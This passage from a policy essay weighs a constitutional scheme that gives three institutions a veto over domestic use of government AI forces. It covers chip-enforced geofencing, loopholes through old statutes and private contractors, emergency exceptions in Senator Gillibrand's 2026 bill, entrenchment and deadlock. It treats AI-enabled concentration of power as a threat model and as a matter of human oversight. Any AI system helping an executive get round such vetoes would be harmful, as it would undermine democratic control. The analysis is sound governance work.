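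The government could also shrink the veto's scope by exempting border units first and then prison guards. If it exempted a tenth of the machines still covered each year, more than half would be outside the veto after seven years. The model scheme treats every exemption as a weakening, which requires the full procedure. The court still has to judge whether a new definition of "police equipment" is an exemption.

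Broad wording let the American authorization of 2001 grow to cover "associated forces" that it never mentioned. The signed order can prevent some of this stretching, because a chip can enforce a boundary on a map and an end date. To this end, Forethought recommends geofencing, which limits where a machine can operate. A chip is much worse at enforcing a purpose. If an order allows drones to "protect public buildings", they may also clear demonstrators from a square beside one.

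*Old statutes.* President Trump used a 1903 law to send the National Guard into cities in 2025. Under the model scheme, no earlier law could authorize AI forces, and no later law could do so by implication. The government could still use human soldiers under the old statutes. It could also hire a private company whose machines the scheme does not cover, so the definition of AI forces must include any machine that can apply force on the government's behalf, whoever owns it.

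The scheme is weakest against a party that stays popular for a long time. Such a party could fill the council, appoint the judges, win 200 seats and then abolish the veto by following every step of the required procedure. The rules would slow the party down and make its intention public, but they would not stop it.

### Paralysis under attack

The obvious objection is that a country under attack cannot wait for three institutions to approve its response. The veto would also block some justified operations. If each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly unwilling or unavailable, a rule that requires all three to approve will block about 14 per cent of them. Letting any two approve would cut that to under 1 per cent. But if each holder independently has a 20 per cent chance of approving a wrongful operation, it would also raise the chance of a wrongful approval from 0.8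 per cent to 10.4 per cent.

It is better to separate the cases. Gillibrand's bill exempts operator-supervised machines that defend a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. It also exempts the interception of surface-to-air missiles. These exceptions depend mostly on what the weapon does, whereas an exception for "invasion" would depend on what the president declares. In 2025, a president declared that a criminal gang was invading the United States.

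Other parts of the bill leave more room for urgency. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis*, a summary from Senator Gillibrand's office, explains that the Pentagon must normally notify Congress 15 days before it deploys a high-consequence AI system, but may do so up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. That exception is reasonable for a notice requirement, but if Congress had to consent, the same exception would let the executive act first whenever it called the circumstances extraordinary.

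Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a rule that AI weapons may not fire on a country's own citizens at home, which would leave domestic insurrections to the human army alone. A deadlock among the veto holders would then not leave the country defenceless, because human soldiers could still act. This safeguard weakens as armies replace soldiers with machines, so a country that relies on it must keep enough soldiers to put down an insurrection.

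The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Forethought concedes that safeguards may slow the adoption of military AI, and that protecting a democracy is pointless if a rival then defeats it. It prefers rules that give up little capability. A veto over domestic use fits that preference fairly well because it does not affect how the forces fight abroad, while a veto over every foreign operation would fit it much less well.

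### Rule by past majorities

Another objection is that a protected veto lets an earlier generation overrule the current one. If repeal takes 200 votes in a 300-member legislature, 101 members can keep a rule that 199 want to remove. AI also changes quickly, so drafters in 2026 may protect the wrong institutions or describe machines that nobody will use in 2036.

The objection is strongest against rules that settle a policy. The model scheme leaves most policy open, since a later majority may disband the AI forces, buy more of them or use human police instead. But that majority cannot quickly remove the next majority's means of stopping the machines. An executive with unchecked AI forces could bind future majorities more firmly than any clause could. The drafters should still keep the clause short and put technical details, such as key lengths, in ordinary laws that the three holders can change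 together.

Critics can also fairly complain that the scheme lets existing institutions entrench themselves. A regional council may represent the people less well than parliament does. Giving it a veto over AI forces does not fix that, and may give its members something to trade for other favours.

### Deadlock and decrees

A veto that blocks too much may lead to the outcome it is meant to prevent, as deadlock in the Weimar Reichstag led to government by decree. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that overly cautious AI rules are more burdensome and easier for those who seek power to remove.

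Some deadlocks come from absence or delay. The scheme could give each veto holder 72 hours to answer. If the holder does not answer, the decision could pass to a standing panel of the same institution, as Germany's Joint Committee acts for both chambers of parliament in war. Silence should never count as consent, because a government could then get approval by arresting the members and waiting out the deadline.

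Other deadlocks come from arbitrary refusals. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which concerns bodies that can veto research, recommends writing down in advance what triggers a veto, and warns against giving one to a single person, who may be biased or politically motivated. If the grounds for vetoing the use of AI forces were published, the holders could quickly approve routine requests, such as using unarmed drones to search for a missing child. The government would learn to write requests that fit the list, so the holders would also have to check that the machines had done what one request described before signing the next.
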